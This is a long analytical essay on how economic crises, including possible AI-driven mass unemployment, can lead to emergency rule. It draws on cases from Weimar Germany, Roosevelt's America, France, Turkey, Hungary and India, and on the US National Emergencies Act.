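Mass unemployment would build up more slowly than an AI incident or an arms-race scare. Companies would lay people off one department at a time or stop hiring graduates, and economists would argue for months about whether AI was the cause. No single event would mark the start or end of the emergency, because nobody has settled how high unemployment must be to count as one. People frightened by a rogue AI system want protection, which an executive can try to provide by giving orders, but people who have lost their jobs want money and work, and in most democracies the executive needs the legislature's consent to pay for either.

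Emergency rule would therefore probably begin with a dispute over the budget. People who lose their jobs stop paying tax on their wages and start claiming benefits, so the government's deficit grows. The legislature then has to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow. If the parties cannot agree on who should bear the cost, the executive may act by decree. This sequence can stop at any step. For example, a government that lenders trust can borrow for years, and a legislature with a firm majority can pass even a painful budget.

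### Brüning's decrees

Germany went through the whole sequence. According to *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021), the number of unemployed rose from 1.4 million in 1928 to 5.6 million in 1932. The last government with a majority in the Reichstag, the German parliament, broke up in March 1930 over how to pay for unemployment insurance. President Paul von Hindenburg then appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Centre Party as chancellor. Brüning had no majority and wanted to balance the budget by raising taxes and cutting spending.

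Article 48 of the constitution let the president take "necessary" measures when public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered. The Reichstag had one strong check, which was that it could require the president to revoke any measure. *July 1930*, a chronicle by Weimarer Republik, shows how Brüning got round this check. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected his budget bill by 256 votes to 193, and Hindenburg issued a modified version as an emergency decree. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and the government reissued the measures in a new decree.

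The September election made Germany harder to govern. The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from less than 3 percent to 18.3 percent, and the Communists also gained. The Social Democrats, still the largest party, were best placed to use the Reichstag's power to revoke decrees, but they had lost votes, feared another dissolution, and considered using that power too dangerous. When Brüning issued more austerity decrees in December, they voted against repealing them, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*. They had also negotiated some concessions, such as exempting the unemployed from health insurance contributions.

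Johnson gives the yearly counts:

| Year | Ordinary laws | Emergency decrees | Days the Reichstag sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 | 94 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 | 13 |

Three chancellors governed by decree in 1932. Hindenburg dropped Brüning at the end of May, and Franz von Papen and then Kurt von Schleicher followed him.

Brüning had a respectable precedent from the hyperinflation of 1923, when Gustav Stresemann's government issued about a dozen economic decrees under Article 48 and then asked the Reichstag for an enabling act, a law that lets the cabinet legislate. The act did not allow the government to cut pensions or unemployment insurance, and it would expire by 31 March 1924, or sooner if the parties in the government changed. They changed within weeks, so the act lapsed, and the Reichstag passed another short-lived act for the next government. The political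 scientist Frederick Watkins, writing in 1939, considered the episode a typical illustration of the benefits of emergency legislation. But the Reichstag had agreed to the 1923 powers and set an end date, whereas in July 1930 it had voted against the measures twice.

By 1932 a chancellor needed the president's support more than he needed votes in the Reichstag. The Nazis and Communists won 319 of the 608 seats that July, so the other parties could not form a majority even together. This left President Hindenburg and a few advisers to choose the government, and in January 1933 they chose Adolf Hitler. On 28 February, the day after the Reichstag fire, Hindenburg signed an Article 48 decree that suspended civil liberties. In March the Reichstag passed an enabling act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. By then the police had arrested many of the Communist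 deputies or driven them into hiding.

Brüning's decrees got officials and voters used to laws that no parliament had passed, although he did not intend this and the decrees did not make Hitler's appointment inevitable. Throughout the Republic, German courts had also refused to review whether measures under Article 48 were necessary, so Hitler inherited a power that judges did not expect to question.

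### Roosevelt and Congress

About a quarter of American workers were unemployed when Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, and most states had closed their banks or limited withdrawals. Two days later Roosevelt declared a national emergency and closed every bank in the country. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law, although the United States was at peace. Congress repaired this weak legal basis on 9 March by passing the Emergency Banking Act in a single day. The act approved what Roosevelt had done and extended the 1917 power to peacetime emergencies. Banks began to reopen on 13 March, but the peacetime power remained in law until Congress replaced it with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977.

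In his inaugural address, Roosevelt had warned that if Congress failed to act, he would ask it for "broad Executive power to wage a war against the emergency". Johnson points out that even in making this threat, Roosevelt conceded that the power would have to come from Congress. He did not need to carry it out, because Congress passed nearly everything he proposed in his first hundred days. The House debated the eleven most important bills for an average of less than four hours each.

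The Supreme Court was less cooperative. In 1935 it struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let the president approve binding codes for whole industries, because Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power. In 1936 it struck down the main farm programme. After winning a landslide that November, Roosevelt asked Congress to let him appoint up to six extra justices. The bill would probably have counted as executive aggrandizement if it had passed, but the Senate, which his own party controlled, blocked it in July 1937. Roosevelt still got much of what he wanted, because the Court had begun to uphold his laws that spring. Elections took place on schedule throughout, and his party lost about 70 House seats in 1938.

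### Why the two countries diverged

Germany held four national elections between September 1930 and March 1933, although violence and intimidation marred the last. Continued elections in the United States therefore do not explain the difference by themselves. Germany's elections kept producing parliaments that could not support a government.

Roosevelt's majority in both chambers probably mattered more, because it let him get money and new powers from Congress about as fast as he could have decreed them. He also had no way to dissolve Congress if it refused. His programmes needed a vote before they could start. A German decree stood until the Reichstag voted it down, so the parties could avoid responsibility for unpopular measures. And the two fastest-growing German parties wanted to abolish the republic, which no large American party did.

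Their policies also differed, since Brüning cut benefits and civil servants' pay while Roosevelt spent on relief and public works. Two countries are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. A large legislative majority also carries its own danger, as in Ecuador, where Rafael Correa had 73 percent of the seats. In 1937, senators from Roosevelt's own party stopped him from enlarging the Supreme Court.

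In January 2016, Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro declared an economic emergency over a collapse in oil income, shortages and inflation. Unemployment was not the main complaint. The opposition had won about two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly the month before. The Assembly rejected the decree, but the Supreme Tribunal ruled it valid. Maduro renewed the emergency repeatedly and ruled by decree while the legislature lost its influence, according to *The Quickest Way to Democratic Demise*, an opinion piece in The Fulcrum by two staff members of Issue One, a group that campaigns for limits on emergency powers.

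Venezuela's economic crisis supplied the reason for consolidating power, but earlier aggrandizement had made it possible. The ruling party had filled the Supreme Tribunal with its supporters before the new Assembly met, and without those judges the decree would have failed. Fraser and Keesing put too much weight on the emergency when they present Venezuela as a democracy that declined through a series of temporary measures.

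### Financial crises and extreme parties

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) tests whether economic trouble regularly radicalizes voters, using the results of 827 national elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. It compares the years before and after systemic banking crises, with data on extreme parties from 1919 onwards. Far-right parties won about 6 percent of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10 percent in the five years after it. The main estimate, which accounts for growth and inflation, is that a far-right party's vote rises by 30 percent, for example from 10 to 13 percent of the total. The far left made no significant gains. Street protests more than doubled, from about 1.2 large incidents a year to just under 3.

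Funke and colleagues did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions. They also found much weaker political effects after severe slumps that did not involve a banking crisis, in which output fell by an average of 5.8 percent a year. This counts against the idea that AI job losses alone would push voters to extremes. But the study classifies slumps by how far output fell, and AI could put people out of work while output kept rising, which none of the 20 countries had experienced for long.

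The far-right category is also broad and includes populist parties such as the UK Independence Party, whose success does not in itself threaten free elections. The effects tend to wear off, too. In a review for the think tank Bruegel, Jérémie Cohen-Setton quotes the finding that most of the political measures are back near their long-run average ten years after a crisis.

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues asked whether Brüning's austerity helped the Nazis. Using data from 98 cities and 1,024 districts for the four elections from 1930 to 1933, they tested whether the Nazi vote rose more in places with deeper spending cuts or larger tax rises, controlling for unemployment and economic output. Because the worst-hit cities might have turned to the Nazis anyway, they also looked at how much of each city's budget had come from national transfers in 1929. National cuts fell hardest on cities that relied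 on transfers, whatever their local politics. The effect estimated this way was slightly larger than in the first test.

*Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that each standard deviation of extra austerity was associated with a Nazi vote share two to five percentage points higher. Cuts to health and welfare spending had the strongest link. Tax increases were also linked to higher Nazi support, though the results for wage taxes are weak in the 1932 elections. Austerity can explain only part of the Nazis' rise, since their national vote share grew by 19 points between September 1930 and July 1932.

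Unemployed Germans were more likely to vote Communist. The Nazis did better among people who were slightly better off and still had something to lose from higher taxes and lower spending. The United States also had very high unemployment at the time without a similar shift to extreme parties, so Galofré-Vilà and colleagues doubt that unemployment alone explains the German result.

If Brüning's spending cuts won votes for the Nazi Party, his emergency powers helped to create the conditions for further emergency rule. The Reichstag had rejected the cuts, so he could make them only by decree. The party's gains then made the Reichstag less able to govern, which left later chancellors more dependent on decrees. A government that used emergency powers to pay unemployment benefits might not start the same cycle.

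### Scenarios of AI unemployment

The best-known scenario of AI-driven unemployment is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. The firm calls it a scenario, not a prediction. It takes the form of a client memo dated June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

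Citrini Research describes a loop in which companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which then improves enough to replace more people. The workers who lost their jobs spend less, so other companies' sales fall and they cut staff too. Many of these workers take lower-paid jobs, which pushes down wages there as well. In one of the memo's examples, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Citrini sees nothing that would naturally stop the loop, because AI keeps getting better and cheaper even as demand falls.

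The memo also describes conditions that could lead to a financial crisis, including defaults on loans to software companies. In Euronews's (2026) summary, households use credit cards and retirement savings to pay their mortgages, and by 2028 the country is heading for another mortgage crisis. If Funke and colleagues' findings apply to a crisis caused by AI, the defaults could have a larger political effect than the layoffs.

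In the scenario, the government is only "starting to consider proposals" in June 2028 and is not ruling by decree. The public has largely stopped expecting a rescue. Fortune (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal of the scenario based on current economic data. Citadel Securities and the firm that published the scenario both make their money in financial markets, and neither was trying to forecast how a government would behave.

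In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, and Akhil Rajan, a law student, consider Citrini's timetable too fast. They note that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States worked until the 1980s. In their worse scenario, a few AI companies charge high prices while their customers shed staff. In the better one, competition keeps AI cheap, so other businesses can cut prices, expand and hire. They expect widespread hardship to create strong pressure for ordinary legislation, such as taxes on AI profits and generous unemployment support. A financial crisis might follow if regulation left the AI companies unable to service their debts.

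Other forecasts also describe job losses without predicting emergency rule. Chase's investor newsletter, *Top Market Takeaways*, repeats a warning from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that unemployment could reach 20 percent, close to the peak of the Great Depression, but the warning doesn't cover political consequences. Futurium's *Seven Feedback Loops* is closer to the German sequence. In one loop, mass unemployment causes unrest, unrest erodes trust in institutions, and the response becomes slower and weaker, which makes conditions worse. *AI 2027*, from 2025, includes job losses among junior programmers and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, but neither leads the government to take new powers.

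Events in 2020 suggest what might come next. US unemployment was 10.2 percent that July, the same rate as in Citrini's memo, though a pandemic had caused it. A $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits expired at the end of the month, and Congress could not agree on a replacement. On 8 August President Trump ordered a smaller supplement, including $300 a week in federal money, and drew up to $44 billion for it from the disaster relief fund. The money covered about six weeks of payments.

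This was a decree in place of legislation, but on a small scale. Trump could spend the money only because Congress had already put it in the fund. A president facing years of AI unemployment would need far more money, and no emergency statute gives the president a general power to raise taxes or pay people an income. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would not help if American companies were replacing American workers.

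An AI slump might also put less strain on the budget than the Depression did. Weimar Germany was getting poorer and could not borrow abroad after 1930. In Citrini's scenario, the American economy produces more than ever in the early stages, but less of the income goes to workers. That would still reduce federal revenue, most of which comes from income and payroll taxes. But the wealth would exist, and Congress could change the law to tax it. States would have less time, because nearly all of them have to balance their budgets.

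### The labour market in late 2026

The latest American figures do not resemble Citrini's scenario. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell because people left the workforce, which shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year, less than prices did.

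Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wants a job already has one, but other economists were alarmed. An ageing population and lower immigration could explain much of the shrinking workforce, and national totals cannot show how many people gave up looking for work because of AI.

UnHerd reported in early 2026 that Salesforce's chief executive said the company had shed 4,000 customer-support workers after AI took over about half the work. In an August 2025 study of payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. The Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole labour market that October and found no clear disruption. The two studies' findings can both be true, but they describe the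 effects of much weaker AI systems than those on sale now.

The Digital Economist's *The First-Rung Problem* (2026) predicts that in the near term AI will close off entry-level jobs before it causes mass layoffs. That would be a poor trigger for an emergency because fewer people would lose an income they already had, tax revenue would hold up for a while, and a president would have no sudden jump in unemployment to cite. The loss of entry-level jobs could still leave a large group of young people with little loyalty to the existing parties.

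### Voters usually get there first

The main objection to this branch is that leaders usually lose office when unemployment is high. Herbert Hoover presided over the first three years of the Depression and carried only six states in 1932. Trump lost in November 2020, three months after he ordered the benefit payments. Voters who are angry about the economy are more likely to remove a president than to trust him with extra powers, and a president who expects to lose has less influence over legislators and officials.

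Funke and colleagues provide some support for this. After banking crises since the Second World War, governing parties' share of the vote has been about 4.4 percentage points below its usual level. But the figure covers whichever parties are in government, including those that took over after the crisis, so it is evidence that governments become weaker, not necessarily that voters throw them out. Parliaments also become more fragmented. A weak government will find it harder to take over the courts, but a fragmented parliament is less able to pass a budget, which was Brüning's reason for using decrees.

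The objection is strongest where elections are held on fixed dates and produce a working majority. The United States has fixed election dates, but its two parties often split control of Congress and the presidency. The objection would be weaker in a country where the president could dissolve the legislature, or where AI had made the government less dependent on its citizens' work and taxes.

Even when voters remove a government, the danger may come from its successor. After a banking crisis in 2001, Turkish voters threw all three governing parties out of parliament in November 2002. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's new party won nearly two-thirds of the seats with 34 percent of the vote. Erdoğan used that majority to begin weakening the checks on his power, years before the 2016 state of emergency.

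## Why emergency powers outlast the crisis

The banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in March 1933 was still in force forty years later, although the banks had begun to reopen within a week. In the early 1970s, the Senate set up a committee to study the effects of ending Truman's 1950 emergency, the only one known to be active. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee found four active emergencies, including two that Richard Nixon had declared, one in 1970 over a postal strike and one in 1971 over foreign trade. The committee also listed about 470 provisions of federal law that gave presidents extra powers in an emergency.

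Many people see cases like this as part of a general pattern called the *ratchet*, in which government power grows in each crisis and only partly recedes afterwards. The best-known version of the argument comes from the economic historian Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). Higgs argues that government grows slowly in normal times, jumps when a crisis begins, stays large while it lasts and then shrinks, but remains above the level that the old trend would have reached. The next crisis starts from this higher level. American federal spending around the First World War followed this pattern. It rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to a peak of $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion a year in the mid-1920s. Prices had risen by about 60 percent since 1916, which explains only part of the increase.

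Higgs focuses more on what the government may order people to do than on what it spends. In a crisis the public wants action but dislikes taxes, so officials turn to conscription, price controls and other commands that hide the cost. Most of these commands lapse afterwards, but by then people are used to them and the next government has a model to copy. The federal government returned the railways to their owners in 1920, after running them for just over two years, but regulated them more tightly than before. In 1932 the Hoover administration modelled a new agency for lending to struggling banks on a wartime one.

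Higgs thinks a crisis enlarges government when people already believe that government should act, and that the experience then strengthens this belief. He does not think a crisis is enough by itself. In the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland's government did very little because most influential people thought it shouldn't do more. The theory is hard to test because Americans changed their minds about government between 1893 and 1933 for many reasons besides crises. Beliefs also can't explain why one decree is still in force and another is not. To explain that, it helps to look at who could end each power and what they would lose by doing so.

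### Renewal takes one signature

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 so that no emergency would be forgotten again. The Act ended the powers based on the four old declarations and made new emergencies lapse after a year unless renewed. It also let Congress end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but no presidential signature.

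In 1983, a Supreme Court ruling in an immigration case effectively ended Congress's power to terminate an emergency by concurrent resolution. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him stay in the country. The House of Representatives then overturned that decision by its own vote, as immigration law allowed. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Court held 7–2 that Congress can change a person's legal position only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. Concurrent resolutions don't go to the president, so the provision for one in the 1976 Act was invalid under the same rule. In 1985, Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

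*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. If every member votes, 34 senators can keep the emergency in place even when the other 501 members of Congress vote to end it. The president can renew the emergency by signing one notice a year.

In early 2019 the House voted 245–182, and the Senate 59–41, to end the emergency President Trump had declared to fund a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, the House fell well short of overriding him, and a second attempt that autumn failed in the same way. President Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump brought it back on his first day back in office in 2025.

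By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Only one had become law, and it ended the Covid-19 emergency on 10 April 2023. Biden signed it, but he had already planned to end that emergency a month later.

The Act also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on each emergency. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee did something similar twice in 1980, under its chairman, Frank Church, who had led the inquiry into the forgotten emergencies. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing whether to end an emergency between then and the 2005–06 session, when a member of the House introduced a resolution. The Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report such a resolution, but congressional leaders can keep that deadline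 from arriving. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule under which the remaining days of that year's session did not count as calendar days for resolutions against the emergencies behind Trump's first tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Going by the renewals it records, 47 were clearly still in force on that date, and the status of several more is uncertain. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), President Trump renewed the emergency on 3 November for its forty-eighth year. His stated reasons were that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that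 the two countries are still carrying out agreements they made in 1981.

All but a handful of the 47 emergencies serve as the legal basis for sanctions and trade restrictions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), mostly against foreign governments and individuals, and do not suspend normal government. Because that law requires a declared emergency, a president who wants to keep sanctions on Iran has to keep renewing the emergency. Some of the persistence therefore comes from how Congress wrote the statute. It still does harm, because when presidents sign dozens of renewal notices a year, nobody can tell from them which emergencies deserve attention. Diamond notes that in January 2026 Trump extended his energy emergency, which affects Americans far more directly, without any further explanation.

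The automatic lapse works when a president has no reason to prevent it. The 2009 swine flu emergency lapsed this way, without a renewal or a formal termination. But a lapse can also have no effect. According to the Brennan Center, a second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically expired for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and presidents have kept renewing it since.

### From emergency decree to ordinary law

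A government can also end an emergency on time and keep the powers. France did this after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law written for the Algerian war. The law let prefects, the central government's local representatives, order searches of homes without a judge's approval, and let the interior minister confine people to their homes.

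French law requires parliament to approve any extension of a state of emergency beyond twelve days. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and parliament later approved five more. On 14 July 2016, President Hollande announced in his Bastille Day interview that he would let the emergency expire at the end of the month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, parliament had extended the emergency by six months.

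If a leader ends an emergency declared over terrorism and an attack follows, the public will blame that decision, whether or not the emergency powers could have prevented the attack. A leader who extends the emergency faces no such sudden backlash, because the harm is gradual and falls on people most voters never meet.

Emmanuel Macron, elected in May 2017, ended France's state of emergency by moving its main powers into ordinary law. The Assembly backed his bill by 415 votes to 127, he signed it on 30 October, and the emergency ended two days later. The law let officials set up security zones around public events, close places of worship for up to six months, restrict the movements of suspects and search homes. Parliament set these powers to expire on 31 December 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent.

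The copied powers are milder than the originals. A judge must authorize home searches. The interior minister can no longer confine suspects to their homes, but can forbid them to leave a municipality and require them to report to the police daily, for up to twelve months in total. Macron's supporters could reasonably argue that a debated statute with judicial oversight was better than a seventh extension of the state of emergency. Critics, including the United Nations' expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, considered the law a permanent state of emergency under another name.

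France's state of emergency ended in November 2017, but officials can still restrict a suspect who has not been convicted of anything. This power is left over from the emergency, and it is fairly well controlled because French courts and voters kept all their power over the government. Anyone who only counted emergencies would miss it, because they would record France's as over.

### Agencies and suppliers

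President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President Trump renewed it again this September (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). Among other things, the declaration lets the president call reservists to active duty. In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, the legal scholar Michael McConnell stresses that Bush went to Congress for his most lasting measures, including the wars and the new surveillance powers. Congress also created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001 to screen air passengers. A year later it created the Department of Homeland Security, which merged 22 agencies with about 170,000 staff and now employs more than 250,000 people.

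Unlike a decree, an agency has employees, a budget and allies, which help protect its programmes. One example is the department's fusion centres, where federal, state and local officers share intelligence. In October 2012, after a two-year bipartisan investigation, a Senate subcommittee reported that the centres' reports were often late or of poor quality, and that it could not identify one that had uncovered a terrorist threat. The department did not know how much it had spent on the centres, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Officials called the findings outdated and misleading, and organizations of police chiefs and sheriffs defended the centres. Many of the centres had by then expanded their work from terrorism to crime and disasters of all kinds, and about 80 operate today.

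Companies have similar reasons to keep a programme going. In 2010 Dana Priest and William Arkin of the *Washington Post* counted 1,931 private companies working on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence, alongside 1,271 government organizations. After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009, the former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff publicly urged airports to install body scanners. He acknowledged that a scanner manufacturer was a client of his consulting firm. He may well have been sincere, since he had supported scanners while in office. Suppliers can help keep a programme going without anyone lying, by making sure that people who already agree with them are heard.

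It is difficult to say how much of the security system survives for these reasons, because terrorists kept planning attacks on aircraft and most passengers want luggage checked. Several rules and programmes did end, though the organizations that ran them remained. In 2011 the US government stopped registering male visitors from a list of mostly Muslim countries. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and three surveillance powers from the USA Patriot Act lapsed in March 2020 when it failed to renew them. In July 2025 the government stopped making passengers take off their shoes, after nearly nineteen years.

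### Rulings that outlive the case

Judges have good reasons not to dispute a president's claim that there is a crisis. They know less than the government, and people could die if they are wrong. But their rulings remain precedent after the crisis ends. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a wartime curfew on Japanese Americans. The following year, in *Korematsu v. United States*, it relied on that ruling to uphold their exclusion from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson warned in his dissent that the principle the Court had approved now "lies about like a loaded weapon" that later governments could use.

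In 2025 the government's lawyers cited a precedent of this kind to defend President Trump's tariffs on goods from nearly every country. When Nixon declared his emergency over foreign trade in August 1971, he also put a 10 percent surcharge on most imports that were subject to duty. He lifted it four months later, but an importer sued for a refund, and in 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the surcharge. The Trading with the Enemy Act let the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the court read this to include taxing them. Congress used the same verb in 1977 when it passed IEEPA, the law Trump invoked for his tariffs.

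The Supreme Court refused to extend the precedent that far when it ruled against the tariffs in February 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026), and Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented (National Agricultural Law Center, *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*).

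The ruling follows others since 2021 in which the Court stopped a pandemic ban on evictions, a vaccination rule for large employers and Biden's cancellation of student debt. Presidents of both parties have lost, which makes it harder to explain the decisions by the justices' political preferences alone. A president who stretches an emergency statute to cover a very large economic policy is now likely to lose in the Supreme Court.

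Yet none of these decisions depended on whether an emergency really existed. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026), from a group that campaigns for smaller government, says the tariff ruling rested on narrow grounds. The Court left the emergency declaration in place and did not settle whether a president could use IEEPA for embargoes or quotas. Trump renewed the trade-deficit emergency on 24 March, a month after losing the tariffs he had declared it to impose. The foundation adds that presidents lose little by declaring an emergency, since the declaration takes effect at once and courts move slowly. The largest tariffs had been in force for about ten months when the Court struck them down.

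Diamond points out that courts often treat a challenge to the declaration itself as a political question that judges should not answer, and that nearly a hundred statutory powers have no meaningful condition except that a declaration exists. One of these powers is a waiver in the Defense Production Act, which Trump used under his energy emergency to avoid limits on how he could direct investment in industry. The waiver arguably contains no standard for a judge to apply. Lower courts have sometimes been bolder under other statutes. A judge Trump had appointed blocked his use of the National Guard in Oregon, finding that his account of conditions there was "simply untethered to the facts".

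On this evidence, judges have become less deferential only on whether a power covers what the president did with it. That gives presidents a reason to choose broader powers, but Trump chose a narrower one on the day he lost in court. He imposed new import duties under a section of the Trade Act of 1974 that caps them at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

### Removing the people who could end it

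In the cases so far, people with the authority to end the emergency powers chose not to or lacked the votes. An executive can also use the emergency to remove those people, and so consolidate power rather than just keep powers left over from the crisis.

More than 240 people died resisting an attempted coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016. Parliament approved a state of emergency within a week and renewed it seven times. The emergency was real, and the government had to find out which officers, officials and judges had been involved. But by the day after the coup attempt, it had suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, far too quickly to have investigated them individually. The police also arrested two members of the Constitutional Court.

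The remaining members of the Constitutional Court soon had to decide whether they could review the emergency decrees. In 1991 the court had held that it could at least check whether a decree really dealt with the emergency, but in October 2016 it abandoned that position and said it had no jurisdiction. The members may have believed this, since the constitution's text gives it some support, but they must also have known what had happened to two of their colleagues.

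The government then used the decrees against its other opponents. It replaced elected mayors with its own appointees in more than 90 towns run by the main pro-Kurdish party. In February 2017 a decree took away the electoral board's power to punish private broadcasters for biased coverage. Two months later 51.4 percent of voters approved the constitutional amendments that created Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's executive presidency. Erdoğan won the first election under the new system in June 2018 and let the emergency expire in July. Parliament promptly passed a law that kept several of its powers for another three years, including the power to dismiss public servants over alleged links to terrorism.

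In March 2020 Hungary's parliament voted 137–53 to let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. Opponents called it the end of Hungarian democracy. That warning seemed exaggerated when the government gave up the power in June, but it took the power back in November. When the pandemic could no longer justify an emergency, parliament amended the constitution in May 2022 to allow one because of a war in a neighbouring country, and Orbán immediately declared an emergency over the war in Ukraine.

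Parliament could have stopped this at any time, but Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority and had been changing the courts and electoral rules since 2010. He therefore had less need than Erdoğan to attack the institutions that could end the emergency. But he used the emergency to weaken rivals. In April 2020, one decree halved state funding for political parties. Another created a special economic zone around a Samsung factory in Göd, a town with an opposition mayor, which moved the factory's local taxes to a county council that Orbán's party controlled.

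Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar despite ten years of executive aggrandizement and rule by decree. By November, Hungary had ended its emergency regime, according to European Commission findings reported in EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

Magyar has been slower to give up a different emergency. Since 2016 Hungary has had a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which the government renews every few months. In September his government extended it to 31 December, although Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that might justify it do not exist. infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026) reports his reasons. He pointed to Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, where he said tens of thousands of people had tried to cross from Morocco in a single day after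 a Spanish court ruling. He argued that even a small legal change could open gaps in the border, and that he needed the remaining weeks to build a lawful system to replace the emergency. He may do so, as Macron did in 2017. Magyar had campaigned against Orbán, who created this emergency, so its survival owes more to the political difficulty of ending it than to any plan to stay in power.

### Posner and Vermeule's reply

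Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, argue that the ratchet is mostly a myth in a 2003 article and in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), both about civil liberties in wartime. If Americans lost some freedom in every crisis and never regained all of it, they would have much less now than in 1800, but they have more. The government prosecuted some two thousand people under the wartime speech laws of 1917 and 1918, mostly for opposing the war, and no president could do the same today. Abraham Lincoln's military arrests ended after the Civil War, and the internment of Japanese Americans ended with the Second World War. In 1988 Congress apologized for the internment and paid each survivor $20,000.

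Posner and Vermeule also question why power would move in only one direction. If inertia keeps emergency measures in place, it should also protect the old rules and make those measures hard to adopt. Some measures may survive because people find them useful. Airlines fitted locked cockpit doors after the September 11 attacks, for example, and few people want to remove them.

Another law professor, Mark Tushnet, has argued that governments may even learn from their excesses. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, and after 2001 it attempted nothing on that scale against its Muslim citizens.

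The long rise in civil liberties is strong evidence that the ratchet effect does not always outweigh other forces. It is weaker evidence that crises have no lasting effect, because the civil rights movement and decades of litigation could have added more freedom than crises removed. Higgs has a similar problem in attributing the growth of government to crises, since government also grew for other reasons. The two sides are also partly discussing different things. Americans today can criticize a war more freely than they could in 1918, but they also live under far more economic regulation, so Higgs could be right about commerce and Posner and Vermeule about speech.

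Posner and Vermeule's question about direction has an answer, at least in some places. Since *Chadha*, an American president can declare an emergency with a signature, but Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one over a veto. Creating a new department takes a majority once, and its opponents then need a majority to abolish it. These are features of particular laws and institutions, and other countries have different ones, which supports Posner and Vermeule's doubt that there is a general tendency. But the American case undermines their suggestion that whatever survives has probably proved useful, because Congress could hardly have judged the usefulness of emergencies that it did not meet to review.

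### Emergencies that did end

India's emergency of 1975 is the strongest counterexample to the view that consolidation of power is irreversible. On 12 June, a court in Allahabad found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of breaking electoral law and annulled her election to parliament. On 25 June, she had the president declare an emergency over "internal disturbance". Her government detained more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the press and postponed the election due in 1976. Parliament, with many opposition members in prison, amended the constitution to stop courts from hearing disputes over her election. In April 1976, the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that detainees could not ask a court to free them while the emergency lasted.

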